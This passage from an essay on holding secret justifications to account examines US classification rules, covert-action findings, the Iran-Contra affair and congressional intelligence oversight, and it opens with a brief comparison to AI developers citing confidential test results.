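# Accountability for decisions justified by secret information, from intelligence agencies to AI developers

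## What it takes to hold a secret reason to account

A secret justification is a reason for a decision that rests on evidence the public may not see. Governments rely on secret justifications to go to war, run covert operations, freeze assets and stop lawsuits, and companies that develop advanced AI do something similar when they cite confidential test results. The practice is often legitimate. A government planning to rescue hostages, for example, cannot publish the plan beforehand. The problem is that the officials who make the decision usually also hold the evidence for it and decide who else may see it, so a doubter has to ask the people under suspicion for the evidence needed to test that suspicion. Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) likens one version of this arrangement to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence".

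Accountability means a duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge the explanation and penalise the decision-maker if it is bad. In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), the law professor Ashley Deeks uses Christina Wells's term "explanatory accountability" for the expectation that officials may have to justify a decision to others or face negative consequences. Secrecy tends to leave the power to judge and the power to penalise with different people. Voters can remove a government but cannot judge evidence they have never seen, while an analyst with a security clearance can judge the evidence but has no power over the minister. In 2006 Alberto Gonzales, then the US attorney general, defended a programme of surveillance without warrants as "extremely helpful" against terrorism but said he could give no examples because the programme was classified. As Sagar observes, citizens who doubt such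 a claim have to base their doubt on something else, such as earlier bad faith. They also cannot simply dismiss all such claims, because they have agreed that some information should stay secret.

A reviewer can examine a secret reason by asking whether it existed when officials made the decision, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the public statement matched it.

Whether a secret reason exists, whether it is sound, and whether it matches what officials say in public are separate questions, and a single case can produce different answers to them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, wrote secret memoranda approving harsh interrogation methods. Other officials relied on the memoranda for several years, but the reasoning in them was poor. Jack Goldsmith, who later headed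 the office and decided in 2004 to rescind them, wrote of an "unusual lack of care and sobriety in their legal analysis". An inspector who checked only that a reason was on file would have passed them. The dispute over the 2003 invasion of Iraq is more about whether leaders' public statements matched the intelligence they had.

The questions also require different kinds of access. A dated document can settle whether a reason existed when the decision was made, even if the reader knows nothing about the subject. Judging whether the evidence supported the reason requires the underlying material and the skill to assess it. Comparing the public statement with the secret one requires access to both and permission to report any discrepancy.

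### Who classifies information and who may see it

In the United States the executive branch decides what to classify, under rules that the president sets in a published executive order. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009, officials must give a reason when they classify a document, and they may not classify one to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. Records lose their classification automatically after twenty-five years, with exceptions for particular categories, and people outside government may ask for a review of a specific document sooner.

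The duty to give a reason can require very little of officials, who can meet it by citing the relevant paragraph of the order, such as "section 1.4(b)". Deeks calls this "multiple choice" reason-giving. The volume of classification makes closer scrutiny hard in any case. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the law scholar David Pozen cites agencies' own count of 23,421,098 classification activities in fiscal year 2008, a record at the time.

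Classified information goes only to people who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. Most of them work for the executive branch, including the inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within. Outside the executive branch, the main readers are the Senate and House intelligence committees and, in some lawsuits, federal judges, who can read disputed documents in private.

### Why secrecy needs a public justification of its own

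In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson describes a conflict within democracy. Citizens need publicity to hold officials to account, yet democratic governments can legitimately claim that some of their work requires secrecy. He proposes that the secrecy itself be justified in public. Citizens may never see a particular document, but they can know and debate the rules under which officials withhold it. Political theorists call this second-order publicity, and the published order on classification is an example.

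Thompson and Amy Gutmann had already worked out a similar test in their 1996 book, *Democracy and Disagreement*. Under that test, a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is withholding details. Citizens must have the chance to decide in advance whether the policy is justified and to review the details after officials have carried it out. Sagar applies the test to secret prisons and concludes that a government could keep each prison's details secret, but only after citizens had approved the general policy of having secret prisons.

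The usual alternative to Thompson's approach is an appeal to necessity. An essay on the American Philosophical Association's site, Blog of the APA (2026), explains that this appeal assumes officials owe the public accountability only until a threat is severe enough for consequences to override that duty. The essay questions whether this can legitimate secrecy. The appeal also makes oversight difficult in practice, because the evidence of the threat's severity will itself be secret. The officials who want the exemption therefore also judge whether the threat is severe enough to justify it. Thompson's approach handles this problem better because citizens settle the rules before anyone invokes an emergency.

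Sagar points out that it still has a weakness, since explaining why something must stay secret can give away part of the secret. Intelligence agencies sometimes refuse even to confirm or deny that a record exists, arguing that either answer would help an adversary. The executive must then again decide how much explanation is safe, so citizens who insist on reasons may get only very general ones.

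Sagar's example is the US intelligence budget. For half a century the agencies resisted publishing even a total. William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, told Congress that publishing a single figure would start an argument about what it included and why it had changed, and that the argument would soon reach the details. A researcher who believed disclosure was harmless sued for budget information, but a federal judge held in 2005 that his belief was "of no moment", because a statute left that decision to the director. In 2007, the year Sagar's article appeared, Congress passed a law requiring publication of the total. So legislators can overrule the executive on what is safe to publish, though here it took them decades.

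### Secrets that outsiders know about and secrets they do not

Public rules help only if people know there is something to ask about. Pozen builds on a distinction between shallow and deep secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988 for disputes between private parties. Suppose an agency is withholding photographs of detainee abuse. If the public knows the photographs exist, they are a shallow secret, and people can demand them, sue for them, or guess at what they show. The photographs are a deep secret if nobody outside the agency suspects it has any such evidence, in which case no one will ask for them.

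The difference matters in practice to people who use the Freedom of Information Act, the US law under which anyone may request government records. They have difficulty requesting records they do not know exist, as Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out. All three questions about a secret reason also depend on knowing that there was a decision. Someone must know this before asking, for example, whether the reason existed in time.

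Most government secrets lie between the extremes, because some officials know and others do not. Pozen therefore treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House staff know, they probably share a background and a habit of discretion. Telling even a handful of Justice Department lawyers changes a great deal, because their main job is to enforce the law, which forbids the killing. They may object and may take the objection to other officials. Timing matters as much. If the public learns of the plot the day after the assassination, Pozen still counts the secret as deep, because the disclosure came too late for anyone to influence the policy.

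The measure is useful because an outsider can apply it without knowing the secret. A legislator can ask how many people from how many departments saw a proposal before the president approved it, and compare the answer with other cases.

Second-order publicity also has a gap, because a government can comply with every published rule on secrecy and still do something that citizens would have forbidden had it occurred to them. Americans in the Second World War knew, and in a general way accepted, that their government was developing weapons in secret. They had no inkling of an atomic bomb, or of the radiation experiments on human subjects that Gutmann and Thompson discuss. Whether those programmes count as deep secrets depends on how broadly one describes what the public had agreed to. Pozen admits that he has no general answer, and suggests asking whether people had meaningful notice of the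 kind of thing officials were doing.

### Whether overseers can check the people they depend on

Citizens cannot read secret evidence, so democracies usually delegate the job to legislators and judges. Sagar doubts that this works as well as it sounds, first because the executive runs the security agencies from day to day and can limit what reaches an overseer. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, for example, learned of the warrantless surveillance programme from the press.

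Under the Freedom of Information Act, judges may review a classified document and decide for themselves whether the law protects it from disclosure, but in practice they rarely contradict the agency. The Supreme Court reasoned in 1985 that the director of central intelligence knows "the whole picture" and judges do not, and in 2003 a federal appeals court said it would be unwise for judges to scrutinize agencies' secrecy claims closely. Each court could have imposed consequences on the agency but declined to judge its explanation.

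Better access would solve some of these problems, and Sagar notes that legislators and judges in Germany, Norway and Canada have more of it. But it would not answer his deeper objection. An ordinary committee keeps a government honest partly because any member can go public. A committee that handles secrets cannot allow that, so it has to settle disagreements by a rule such as majority vote. A majority from the president's party may cover for the president, and an opposition majority may release or withhold secrets for its own advantage. Citizens cannot tell whether this is happening, because the proceedings are as secret as the evidence, so they have to trust the committee instead of the officials it oversees.

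Sagar concludes that democracies end up relying heavily on leaks. He also holds that evidence cannot settle the matter, since citizens will not know when oversight has succeeded. That seems too strong, because records do open eventually, if often late and incomplete, and they can show what a committee received in a given year and what it missed. Although such records cannot establish whom to trust today, they can inform the design of new oversight arrangements by showing which earlier ones tended to deliver evidence to overseers.

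### What reasons can achieve in secret

If outside checks are this fragile, it matters whether a duty to give reasons has any effect inside the government. Deeks argues that it does. She thinks public reasons are almost always better than secret ones, but that secret reasons are better than none.

Part of the effect comes from writing the reason, which makes an official slow down, consider alternatives and pass the draft through colleagues who may attack it. Under the guidance President Obama approved in 2013 for strikes on terrorist suspects, anyone who proposed to authorise strikes on people other than identified high-value targets had to explain why American policy goals made that necessary. Senior officials then assessed the explanation. Giving a reason also constrains an official's later decisions. Deeks imagines a general who frees one prominent detainee and explains why in a classified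 memorandum. Officials in several departments now know his grounds, and they will want an explanation if he decides a similar case the other way.

People who read a secret reason have some leverage even when they cannot overturn the decision. Subordinates can work slowly, and allied governments can decline to help. Officials also write with later readers in mind, including the next administration and, after a leak, the public. One former CIA lawyer described applying a "Washington Post test" to covert programmes, asking how Americans would view the information if it appeared in the newspaper. This test presumably works best on officials who think a leak is likely. Kant proposed a similar test, under which a policy is wrong if the maxim behind it could not survive publicity. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Kant's test leaves room for actual secrecy because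 it is hypothetical. The entry quotes the philosopher David Luban, who replied that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make publicity more likely.

It is hard to establish how much all this achieves. Deeks draws many of her examples from documents that later became public, and officials may have reasoned more carefully in controversial cases because they feared exposure. She considers the examples fairly representative because officials cannot always predict which decisions will come out, which is plausible but still an inference. Some of the most favourable testimony comes from participants. In *Deliberative Constitutionalism in the National Security Setting*, DeRosa and Regan (2018) describe the Lawyers Group, in which lawyers from the security agencies meet to argue over the legality of proposed operations, and they believe it can partly make up for the lack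 of public scrutiny. From 2009 to 2011, Mary DeRosa was legal adviser to the National Security Council, the official who convenes the group. She and Regan also acknowledge that lawyers feel pushed to find a justification when policymakers think an action will save lives, and that secrecy leaves them few peers to consult.

Deeks concedes a good deal herself:

- The constraint is weak. Officials can go through the motions, and the readers of a reason may think too much alike, or have too little freedom, to object.
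- The public may take false comfort from assurances about rigorous internal debate that it cannot test. The reason on file may not even be the real one.
- Writing reasons takes time, and agencies that agree an operation is lawful sometimes cannot agree on why.
- A bad secret reason may do more harm than no reason, because it sets a precedent and nobody outside is there to correct it.

Deeks says that giving a reason improves a decision even with no audience, but the studies she cites found that people reason most carefully when they expect someone to review the result. Wells doubted that a 2009 policy requiring agencies to justify their secrecy claims to the Justice Department would produce much accountability, because no explanation had to leave the executive branch. Her doubt is well founded if accountability requires someone who can impose consequences. Deeks's strongest proposals therefore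 involve Congress, which could demand classified reasons more often and insist on getting them in writing.

A written reason records what officials claimed and when, but it doesn't let overseers ask follow-up questions. In August 2020 the director of national intelligence, John Ratcliffe, cut back in-person briefings to Congress on election security, and legislators would reportedly get written updates instead. In *The Importance of Giving Reasons (Even in Secret)* (2020), Deeks objected that the change took away legislators' chance to compel explanations beyond what Ratcliffe chose to write down.

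## Putting the reason in writing before a covert action

American law's most complete rule on written reasons applies to covert action, in which the government tries to influence conditions abroad while hiding its role. Before an operation begins, the president must sign a finding, a written determination that the operation is necessary. In the first decades of the Cold War, presidents had good reason to avoid signing approvals for these operations.

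### Why presidents avoided signing

A covert operation is useful partly because the government behind it can deny involvement. In *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, the congressional analyst DeVine (2022) quotes a Defense Department definition under which planners conceal the sponsor or "permit plausible deniability". Deniability also protected presidents at home. If a newspaper exposed an operation, the president could say that subordinates had acted without his approval, as long as no signed order turned up.

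Congress rarely asked about covert operations. When President Eisenhower authorised the Central Intelligence Agency to organise the overthrow of Iran's elected government in 1953, no statute required him to tell Congress, and no committee existed specifically to ask about such operations. Anyone who later wanted to hold a president accountable for one might have struggled to prove that he had approved it.

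That changed after the press reported on CIA operations in Southeast Asia and on the agency's surveillance of antiwar activists in the United States. Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which President Ford signed on December 30, 1974. Cumming (2006) explains in *Covert Action* that the CIA could no longer spend appropriated money on a covert action until the president had found that the operation was important to national security. The president also had to describe the operation to the six appropriate congressional committees "in a timely fashion". He could still deny an operation to foreigners, but if he told Congress that the CIA had acted without him, he would also be admitting that it had spent the money illegally.

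The amendment did not require a written finding or define "timely", and it covered only the CIA and only appropriated funds. In 1980 Congress limited the required notice to the two intelligence committees and let the president tell only a few congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances, but it again set no deadline for late notice.

### What a finding must contain now

The current rules are in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, which is section 3093 of Title 50. The president must determine that an operation is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and is important to national security. The finding that records this determination has to meet five conditions:

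- It must be in writing. If the country has to act before anyone can prepare a finding, officials must make a written record of the president's decision at the time and turn it into a finding within 48 hours.
- Outside that emergency allowance, it cannot approve a covert action, or any part of one, that has already happened.
- It must name every government department, agency or entity that may fund the operation or take a significant part in it. Participants from outside the CIA must follow either the CIA's rules or written rules of their own agency.
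- It must state whether the government expects to use a third party, such as a foreign government or a private company, to pay for the operation or play a significant part. It does not have to identify that party.
- It cannot authorise a violation of the Constitution or of any US statute.

The last condition does not mention international law. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) suggests that legislators ask about it themselves, and quotes a nominee for CIA general counsel who said that the United States complies with international law "to the extent possible" in covert action. Section 3093 also forbids covert action intended to influence politics, public opinion or the media inside the United States. Section 3094 forbids any agency to spend money on a covert action until there is a finding.

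The president must report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the operation starts. He may limit the report to a small group of leaders known as the Gang of Eight, or in other cases inform the committees afterwards, "in a timely fashion" and with an explanation for the delay. The 48-hour limit applies only to writing the finding, not to telling Congress, and the statute still doesn't specify how many days late notice may take. The committees cannot veto a finding, although Congress can later refuse to fund the operation.

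Deniability remains an aim of covert action, but since 2014 the president has also had to keep a written plan for each type of activity involved, for responding if that activity becomes public.

### The arms sales to Iran

The Reagan administration's secret missile sales to Iran produced three findings in about six weeks. In the summer of 1985, Israel proposed that Iran receive missiles in exchange for seven American hostages held in Lebanon. According to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987), President Reagan let Israel go ahead without signing a finding or notifying Congress, although his own executive order and directive required written approval for every covert operation. Israel shipped 504 anti-tank missiles in August and September, and the captors freed one hostage. In November, Reagan approved a deal for HAWK anti-aircraft missiles, and Israel sent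 eighteen, but the captors released no one.

Reagan signed a finding on December 5, eleven days after the November 24 shipment. The shipment would violate today's statute, which allows a delay of no more than 48 hours even in an emergency.

The CIA had drafted that finding, and its deputy director, John McMahon, had been pressing for a signature. The finding's main purpose was to approve the shipment after the fact, which section 3093 now forbids. It described a trade of arms for hostages and did not mention better relations with Iran. John Poindexter, who had just become national security adviser, presented it to Reagan without the usual review. Poindexter and Attorney General Edwin Meese testified that nobody had consulted Meese.

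Very few people knew that the document existed. According to the committees' full report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the original went into a safe at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. Nobody made a copy, even for the CIA, and McMahon could recall no other finding handled that way. On the day Reagan signed the finding, Poindexter briefed Secretary of State George Shultz about the Iran initiative but didn't mention it. Two days later, Reagan debated further sales with his senior advisers. Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger argued strongly against them, and Weinberger called them illegal. According to Weinberger and McMahon, nobody mentioned the November shipment or the finding.

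The advisers disagreed afterwards about what Reagan had decided at that meeting. Weinberger told an aide that the plan was finished, while Poindexter thought the president wanted to pursue every means of freeing the hostages. McMahon believed Reagan had made no decision. A written record circulated the next day would have exposed the disagreement while the opponents could still act on it.

The December finding lasted less than a year. By November 1986 the sales had become public, cabinet members disagreed about what had happened the previous November, and Meese arranged for his staff to examine the documents. In testimony published by Brown University, Poindexter said his military assistant brought him the finding on November 21 and said people would "have a field day" with it. Poindexter tore it up and put it in the basket for papers to be burned because he thought it would embarrass the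 president politically. He testified that Reagan had not authorised the destruction.

Three days later, Meese told a meeting that the HAWK shipment was possibly illegal but that the president "didn't know", according to *Chapter 27* of the report by Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who investigated the affair. The destroyed finding recorded Reagan's approval of that shipment, though he later said he did not remember signing it (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The finding carried little weight as legal permission because it came after the shipment, but it was important evidence, and Poindexter destroyed it for that reason.

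Current law requires that the chairman of each intelligence committee receive a signed copy of a finding, so an aide could not eliminate the record by destroying one copy. This safeguard works only if the president sends the copies. The congressional investigators concluded that the administration never intended to disclose the December finding, and section 3093 itself contains no penalty for withholding one.

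Reagan signed another finding on January 6, 1986, to authorise further shipments. The CIA's general counsel then warned that selling American weapons through Israel might violate the Arms Export Control Act. On Meese's advice, Reagan decided to ship the missiles directly from the United States and signed a new finding on January 17. The Associated Press's *Text of Reagan 'Finding' That OKd Arms Sale* (1987) reproduces it in full. The finding contains no clause approving earlier shipments, although the news agency's introduction calls the authorisation retroactive.

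The January 17 finding would meet several of today's conditions. Reagan signed it before the shipments it covered, and it states that third countries and other third parties would take part. But its heading describes a CIA operation, although NSC staff ran the sales through a private network under Richard Secord, a retired general. A finding now has to name every government entity with a significant role, so it would have to name the NSC staff but not Secord's network.

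The operation's legality is less certain. North Carolina State University's *More Details of the Iran Contra Scandal* reproduces Walsh's conclusion that the sales may have violated the Arms Export Control Act. If they did, no finding could authorise them under the current statute. But the president and his lawyers make the first judgment about legality, as Reagan and Meese did in 1986.

In the January finding, Reagan also ordered the director of central intelligence not to tell Congress "until I otherwise direct". The White House released the text almost a year later, on January 9, 1987. A president can still delay notice, but must then inform the committees in a timely fashion and explain the delay. An open-ended order not to tell Congress seems inconsistent with that duty, but the statute sets no time limit, so a determined government lawyer could argue that a delay of many months was timely.

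The other half of the affair had no finding. After Congress cut off military aid to the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, NSC staff secretly raised $34 million for them from other countries and added profits from the sales to Iran. The Hughes-Ryan rule applied only to the CIA's appropriated funds, so it didn't cover an operation run by different staff with different money, though the president's own orders did. The finding requirement now covers any government entity and any funds available to it.

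### From the 1987 directive to the 1991 law

Reagan first responded by tightening the executive branch's own rules. In a letter from the White House (1987) to the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, he agreed that findings should be in writing, should never be retroactive and should expire unless renewed. He also promised that, in all but the most exceptional circumstances, Congress would learn of an operation within two working days of its start. He considered the existing statute adequate and proposed to put these principles into executive documents.

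Later that year the White House issued National Security Decision Directive 286, which in some respects required more than the statute does today. Officials had to submit each proposed finding with an assessment of its risks and a description of the resources it needed. A group of senior NSC members would normally receive the papers four days before meeting to review them, and their dissents had to reach the president. The group would also review every operation at least once a year, after which the operation's authority would lapse unless the president renewed it or directed otherwise. If notice to Congress was more than two working days late, officials had to record the grounds and reconsider them every ten days. The directive also included a form of the publicity test. Where possible, officials were to undertake covert action only if they were confident that Americans would find it sensible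 once revealed.

These were good rules, but Reagan had already disregarded his own earlier requirement of written approval. A more basic weakness, Cumming points out, is that the executive branch can revise or revoke a directive without asking Congress.

Congress took longer to act. In 1988 the Senate passed a bill that would have required the president to notify Congress of a covert action within 48 hours if he had not done so beforehand, but the House never voted on it. Both chambers agreed on a broader reform in 1990, but President George H. W. Bush pocket-vetoed it, letting it die unsigned after Congress adjourned. He objected to language in the accompanying report saying that late notice was expected "within a few days". He also objected to, among other things, a provision that would have counted an American request for a foreign government or private citizen to conduct a covert action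 as a covert action.

The 1991 law omitted that provision and required notice in a "timely fashion" without setting a specific deadline. Bush signed it and noted with satisfaction that the notice requirement had not changed in substance. In return, Congress put into statute for the first time a definition of covert action, the requirement of a written finding and the ban on retroactive approval. It did not adopt the investigators' proposals that findings expire after a year and that the attorney general receive every draft.

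Dropping the provision on requests leaves some doubt about whether a repeat of August 1985 would require a finding. American officials who use a foreign government in their own operation need a finding that mentions its participation, but if they merely encourage an ally to act, they might argue that the United States has conducted no covert action.

### What a finding records and what it leaves out

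A finding can be very short. *Finding Pursuant to Section 662* (Reagan, 1981), which the president signed and dated for Nicaragua, gives its scope as "Central America". In the redacted version, its purpose is to support and conduct paramilitary operations against a target that the censor has removed.

Even this much establishes who approved the operation and when, and gives later reviewers a stated purpose to compare with other explanations. Such a comparison would have helped with Nicaragua, where congressional investigators called the administration's rationale "chameleon-like". The administration first told Congress that it wanted to stop weapons from reaching El Salvador. It later spoke of harassing the Nicaraguan government, and eventually of removing foreign forces and restoring democratic reforms.

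But a finding does not have to include the evidence for the president's judgment or an assessment of its strength. The January 1986 finding refers to "moderate elements" inside and outside Iran's government and proposes to help them by supplying weapons. Six weeks earlier McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, had told Reagan that he knew of no moderates in Iran, because Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's leader, had killed most of them. McMahon expected the weapons to go to the front against Iraq and strengthen the existing regime. The finding includes none of this, so a legislator who received it would have seen the theory behind the policy but not McMahon's reasons for rejecting it.

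The stated purpose can also be misleading. The December finding described a plain exchange of arms for hostages. Poindexter testified that he wanted to improve on it by stating the objectives more clearly, and the January version listed a more moderate Iranian government as the first aim, intelligence as the second and the hostages' release as the third. But the investigators wrote that Reagan went ahead with the sales to get the hostages back. Even if Poindexter believed in the wider aims, the change illustrates Deeks's warning that the recorded reason may not be the real one. A reviewer who saw only the January text could not have known that the stated purpose had changed.

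Legislators have to ask for further information about a covert action. On request, agencies must give the intelligence committees material about the action, and since 2010 the statute has expressly required this to include the action's legal basis. The Congressional Research Service suggests that legislators ask what premises about the threat justify the operation and what precedents it has. It also warns that the few outsiders with access may accept those premises too easily.

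### Changing an operation after the president has approved it

Covert operations can continue for years under a finding written for different circumstances. The 1987 directive dealt with this through the Memorandum of Notification, which the president uses to approve a substantial change to an operation, update the finding or cancel it. A memorandum could not introduce an unrelated purpose, because the actions it authorised had to serve national security in the way an earlier finding had described.

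The statute requires the president to notify Congress in writing of any significant change to an approved covert action, and of any significant undertaking within it. In deciding whether an undertaking is significant, the president must consider, among other things, whether it risks loss of life, expands existing authority, costs a great deal or could seriously damage diplomatic relations if exposed. Congress added this list in 2010. The president still decides what is significant, but the list makes it harder to claim that a new lethal operation is a routine detail.

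Before these rules, notice of changes depended partly on informal agreements. After the mining of Nicaragua's harbours in 1984, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee negotiated reporting procedures with William Casey, then director of central intelligence. In 1986 they added a promise of prior notice whenever an operation was to supply significant military equipment for the first time. Cumming notes that they reportedly did so several months after Reagan signed the January finding, which authorised missile transfers that the committee knew nothing about.

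Someone reviewing an operation later needs to read more than the original finding, because a strike might be based on a memorandum signed years after the finding, for reasons the finding does not mention.

### Secret military operations that need no finding

These rules apply only to covert action as the statute defines it, which excludes "traditional military activities", a phrase the statute does not explain. The legislators who negotiated the 1991 text said they meant activities under a US military commander, related to hostilities that are under way or anticipated, in which the American role in the overall operation is apparent or the government will acknowledge it. Hostilities count as anticipated once the top civilian command has approved the activities or the operational planning for them.

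Individual actions within such an operation can remain secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) describes "operational preparation of the environment", the military's term for work such as close reconnaissance of a target or moving forces into an area before a mission. This work needs no finding. Congress has complained that the military uses the label too freely and so avoids oversight by the intelligence committees. According to the report, the armed services committees oversee these operations instead, and the Pentagon generally notifies them after an operation has begun.

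Some support for a future military operation requires a finding, and some does not. A Senate report on the 1991 law treated hiding weapons or leasing property in advance as routine support, provided the United States acted alone and would acknowledge the operation as a whole. The report did not treat secretly recruiting or training foreigners in another country as routine, so that would generally need a finding. Two American teams could do similar work in the same country under different rules, depending on who commanded them and whether the United States meant to acknowledge the overall operation.

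### The authorisation for Venezuela in 2025

On October 15, 2025, President Trump confirmed that he had authorised the CIA to conduct covert operations inside Venezuela, shortly after the New York Times reported it. According to Michigan Public's *Trump confirms the CIA is conducting covert operations inside Venezuela* (2025), an Associated Press report, he said he authorised them because Venezuela had "emptied their prisons" into the United States and because drugs were arriving from there by sea. He declined to say whether the CIA could act against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

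Trump confirmed that an authorisation existed and gave two reasons for it, but the details come from the press. According to SAN's *Trump signals escalation of US conflict with Venezuela*, the New York Times reported a finding that allowed lethal action in Venezuela and the Caribbean. Trump did not release the text, so outsiders cannot check whether his public reasons match the purpose stated in the finding he signed.

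They also cannot judge the evidence. By mid-October the US military had separately destroyed at least five boats that it accused of carrying drugs, killing 27 people. Two American officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had shown lawmakers no hard evidence of drugs aboard and had pointed only to video clips already on social media. The officials were describing the military strikes, and the evidence behind the finding may be better.

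In December 2025 a drone struck a Venezuelan dock. *CIA behind strike at Venezuelan dock* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Michigan Public, cites two anonymous sources who attributed the strike to the CIA. Trump described the target but would not say whether the CIA or the military had attacked it. If the sources were right, the strike required a presidential finding that covered it, and probably a separate written notice to Congress because of the risk to life. The military's strikes on boats, at least thirty by then, needed no finding because the government acknowledged them.

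The reporters suggested that Trump might have chosen the CIA because he expected lawmakers to scrutinize a CIA strike less than a military one. That is speculation, but it is consistent with the law, which requires a signed reason for a CIA strike and lets him show it only to legislators who must keep it secret.

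## Telling the legislature's intelligence committees

A signed finding does little for accountability unless someone outside the executive branch reads it. Before the mid-1970s, the CIA briefed a few senior members of Congress. Observers cited by the Congressional Research Service described these briefings as oral, often cursory, and limited to committee chairmen, ranking members (the senior minority-party members) and one or two senior aides.

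### Two investigations and two permanent committees

The press reports that prompted the Hughes-Ryan Amendment also led each chamber to open an investigation in 1975. Senator Frank Church's committee negotiated with the Ford administration for documents and published much of what it found, including CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro and Patrice Lumumba and the FBI's campaign to discredit Martin Luther King Jr. Representative Otis Pike's committee asked whether the agencies were worth their cost, and fought the White House openly over documents. In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold Pike's report until the president had cleared it. Someone leaked a copy, and the Village Voice printed much of it the next month.

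Church's committee recommended a permanent successor with power over the agencies' budgets, and the Senate created one in May 1976. After the quarrel over Pike's report, the House waited until July 1977 to create its own. The founding resolutions reserved seats on the new committees for members of the armed services and appropriations committees, which had handled intelligence until then. Both intelligence committees can issue subpoenas, and each year they write a bill authorising intelligence spending, with most of the figures in a classified annex.

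Since 1980 the law has required the executive to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The duty covers significant activities, whether under way or anticipated, as well as serious failures and illegal acts. A 2017 directive gives examples of what agencies must report, such as an operation with a foreseeable risk of exposure and loss of life, or a collection technique that departs significantly from earlier ones. Agencies should generally send written notice within fourteen days. But the fourteen days start when the agency itself decides that the activity is reportable, and the statute also allows for "due regard" to protecting sensitive sources and methods. A committee therefore depends on the agency to recognise what the committee would want to know.

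### Who hears the secret

The executive can brief a whole intelligence committee, a handful of leaders, or every member of a chamber. Custom governs much of what happens in the room, and administrations vary it, but the usual conditions are these:

| | Full intelligence committee | Gang of Eight | All members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attends | The members of one committee | The party leaders of both chambers, and the chair and ranking member of each intelligence committee | Every senator or every representative, in separate sessions |
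| Staff | Cleared committee staff attend and follow up | Usually none | Usually none |
| Notes | Staff keep notes and documents in secure rooms | Members usually cannot take notes | Members take little or nothing away |
| What an objector can do | Request documents, call witnesses, propose a subpoena or try to cut the money | Complain to the president or ask him to brief more people | Criticise the policy in general terms and vote against it |

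When the president limits notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight, after 180 days he must either give the rest of both committees access to the finding or explain why he will not. For other sensitive intelligence work, agencies sometimes brief only the two chairs and two ranking members, known as the Gang of Four. The Congressional Research Service notes that no statute or committee rule provides for these briefings, though committee leaders have reportedly accepted them.

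A member who wants to tell the public has few safe ways to do it. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, so Senator Mike Gravel could read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting in 1971, but their own chamber can still discipline them. Under the 1976 resolution, the Senate committee may vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. The House intelligence committee used a similar rule in 2018 to release, on a party-line vote, a Republican memorandum attacking an FBI surveillance application. President Trump did not object. The episode fits Sagar's worry that a majority will use its control over secrets for its own advantage.

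### Rockefeller's letter about warrantless surveillance

In late 2001 the National Security Agency began intercepting some Americans' international communications without warrants. The Bush administration told the leaders of the intelligence committees but not most other members. On July 17, 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing with Vice President Dick Cheney and the other committee leaders. In a handwritten letter to Cheney that day, Rockefeller said that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, without staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices.

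The briefing had reminded Rockefeller of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search personal data. It was run by John Poindexter, the former national security adviser who had torn up the Iran finding. Congress and the press knew about that project, and Congress cut off its funding within months of Rockefeller's letter, although some of the research continued elsewhere. The surveillance programme he had been briefed on kept running. Rockefeller released his letter in December 2005, after the New York Times had revealed the programme.

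Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, answered that senators had significant tools for influencing the executive and accused Rockefeller of "feigning helplessness". Rockefeller could have pressed harder for a briefing of the full committee. But most of a senator's tools require allies, and he could not tell potential allies what he objected to. Alfred Cumming of the Congressional Research Service concluded in January 2006 that the restriction appeared inconsistent with the law, which allows small briefings only for covert action, because the surveillance did not seem to qualify.

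The letter at least recorded the date and content of one objection. No similar record settles what happened on March 10, 2004, when the White House called in the Gang of Eight because the Justice Department would not approve part of the programme. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, testified in 2007 that the leaders had agreed the surveillance should continue. Rockefeller and other Democrats who attended denied it. Gonzales had written notes on the meeting a few days later, at the president's request, so the best-known record came from one side of the dispute.

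### The Senate's study of CIA detention

The CIA's secret detention programme also began with restricted briefings. The agency told committee leaders about its harsh interrogation methods from September 2002, but most members of the Senate committee heard about them only on September 6, 2006, the day President Bush acknowledged the programme in a speech. After the press reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, committee staff read the cables describing what the tapes had shown. Because of what the staff found, the committee voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 for a full study.

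Staff eventually reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. The CIA had told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress that its interrogation methods produced intelligence it could not otherwise have obtained, and Justice Department lawyers had relied on that claim in their secret memoranda. To test the claim, staff took the 20 successes the CIA had cited most often or most prominently, such as a plot stopped or a terrorist captured. They traced each one through the agency's cables to see what the CIA had already known, where new information had come from, and what interrogators had done to the detainee by then.

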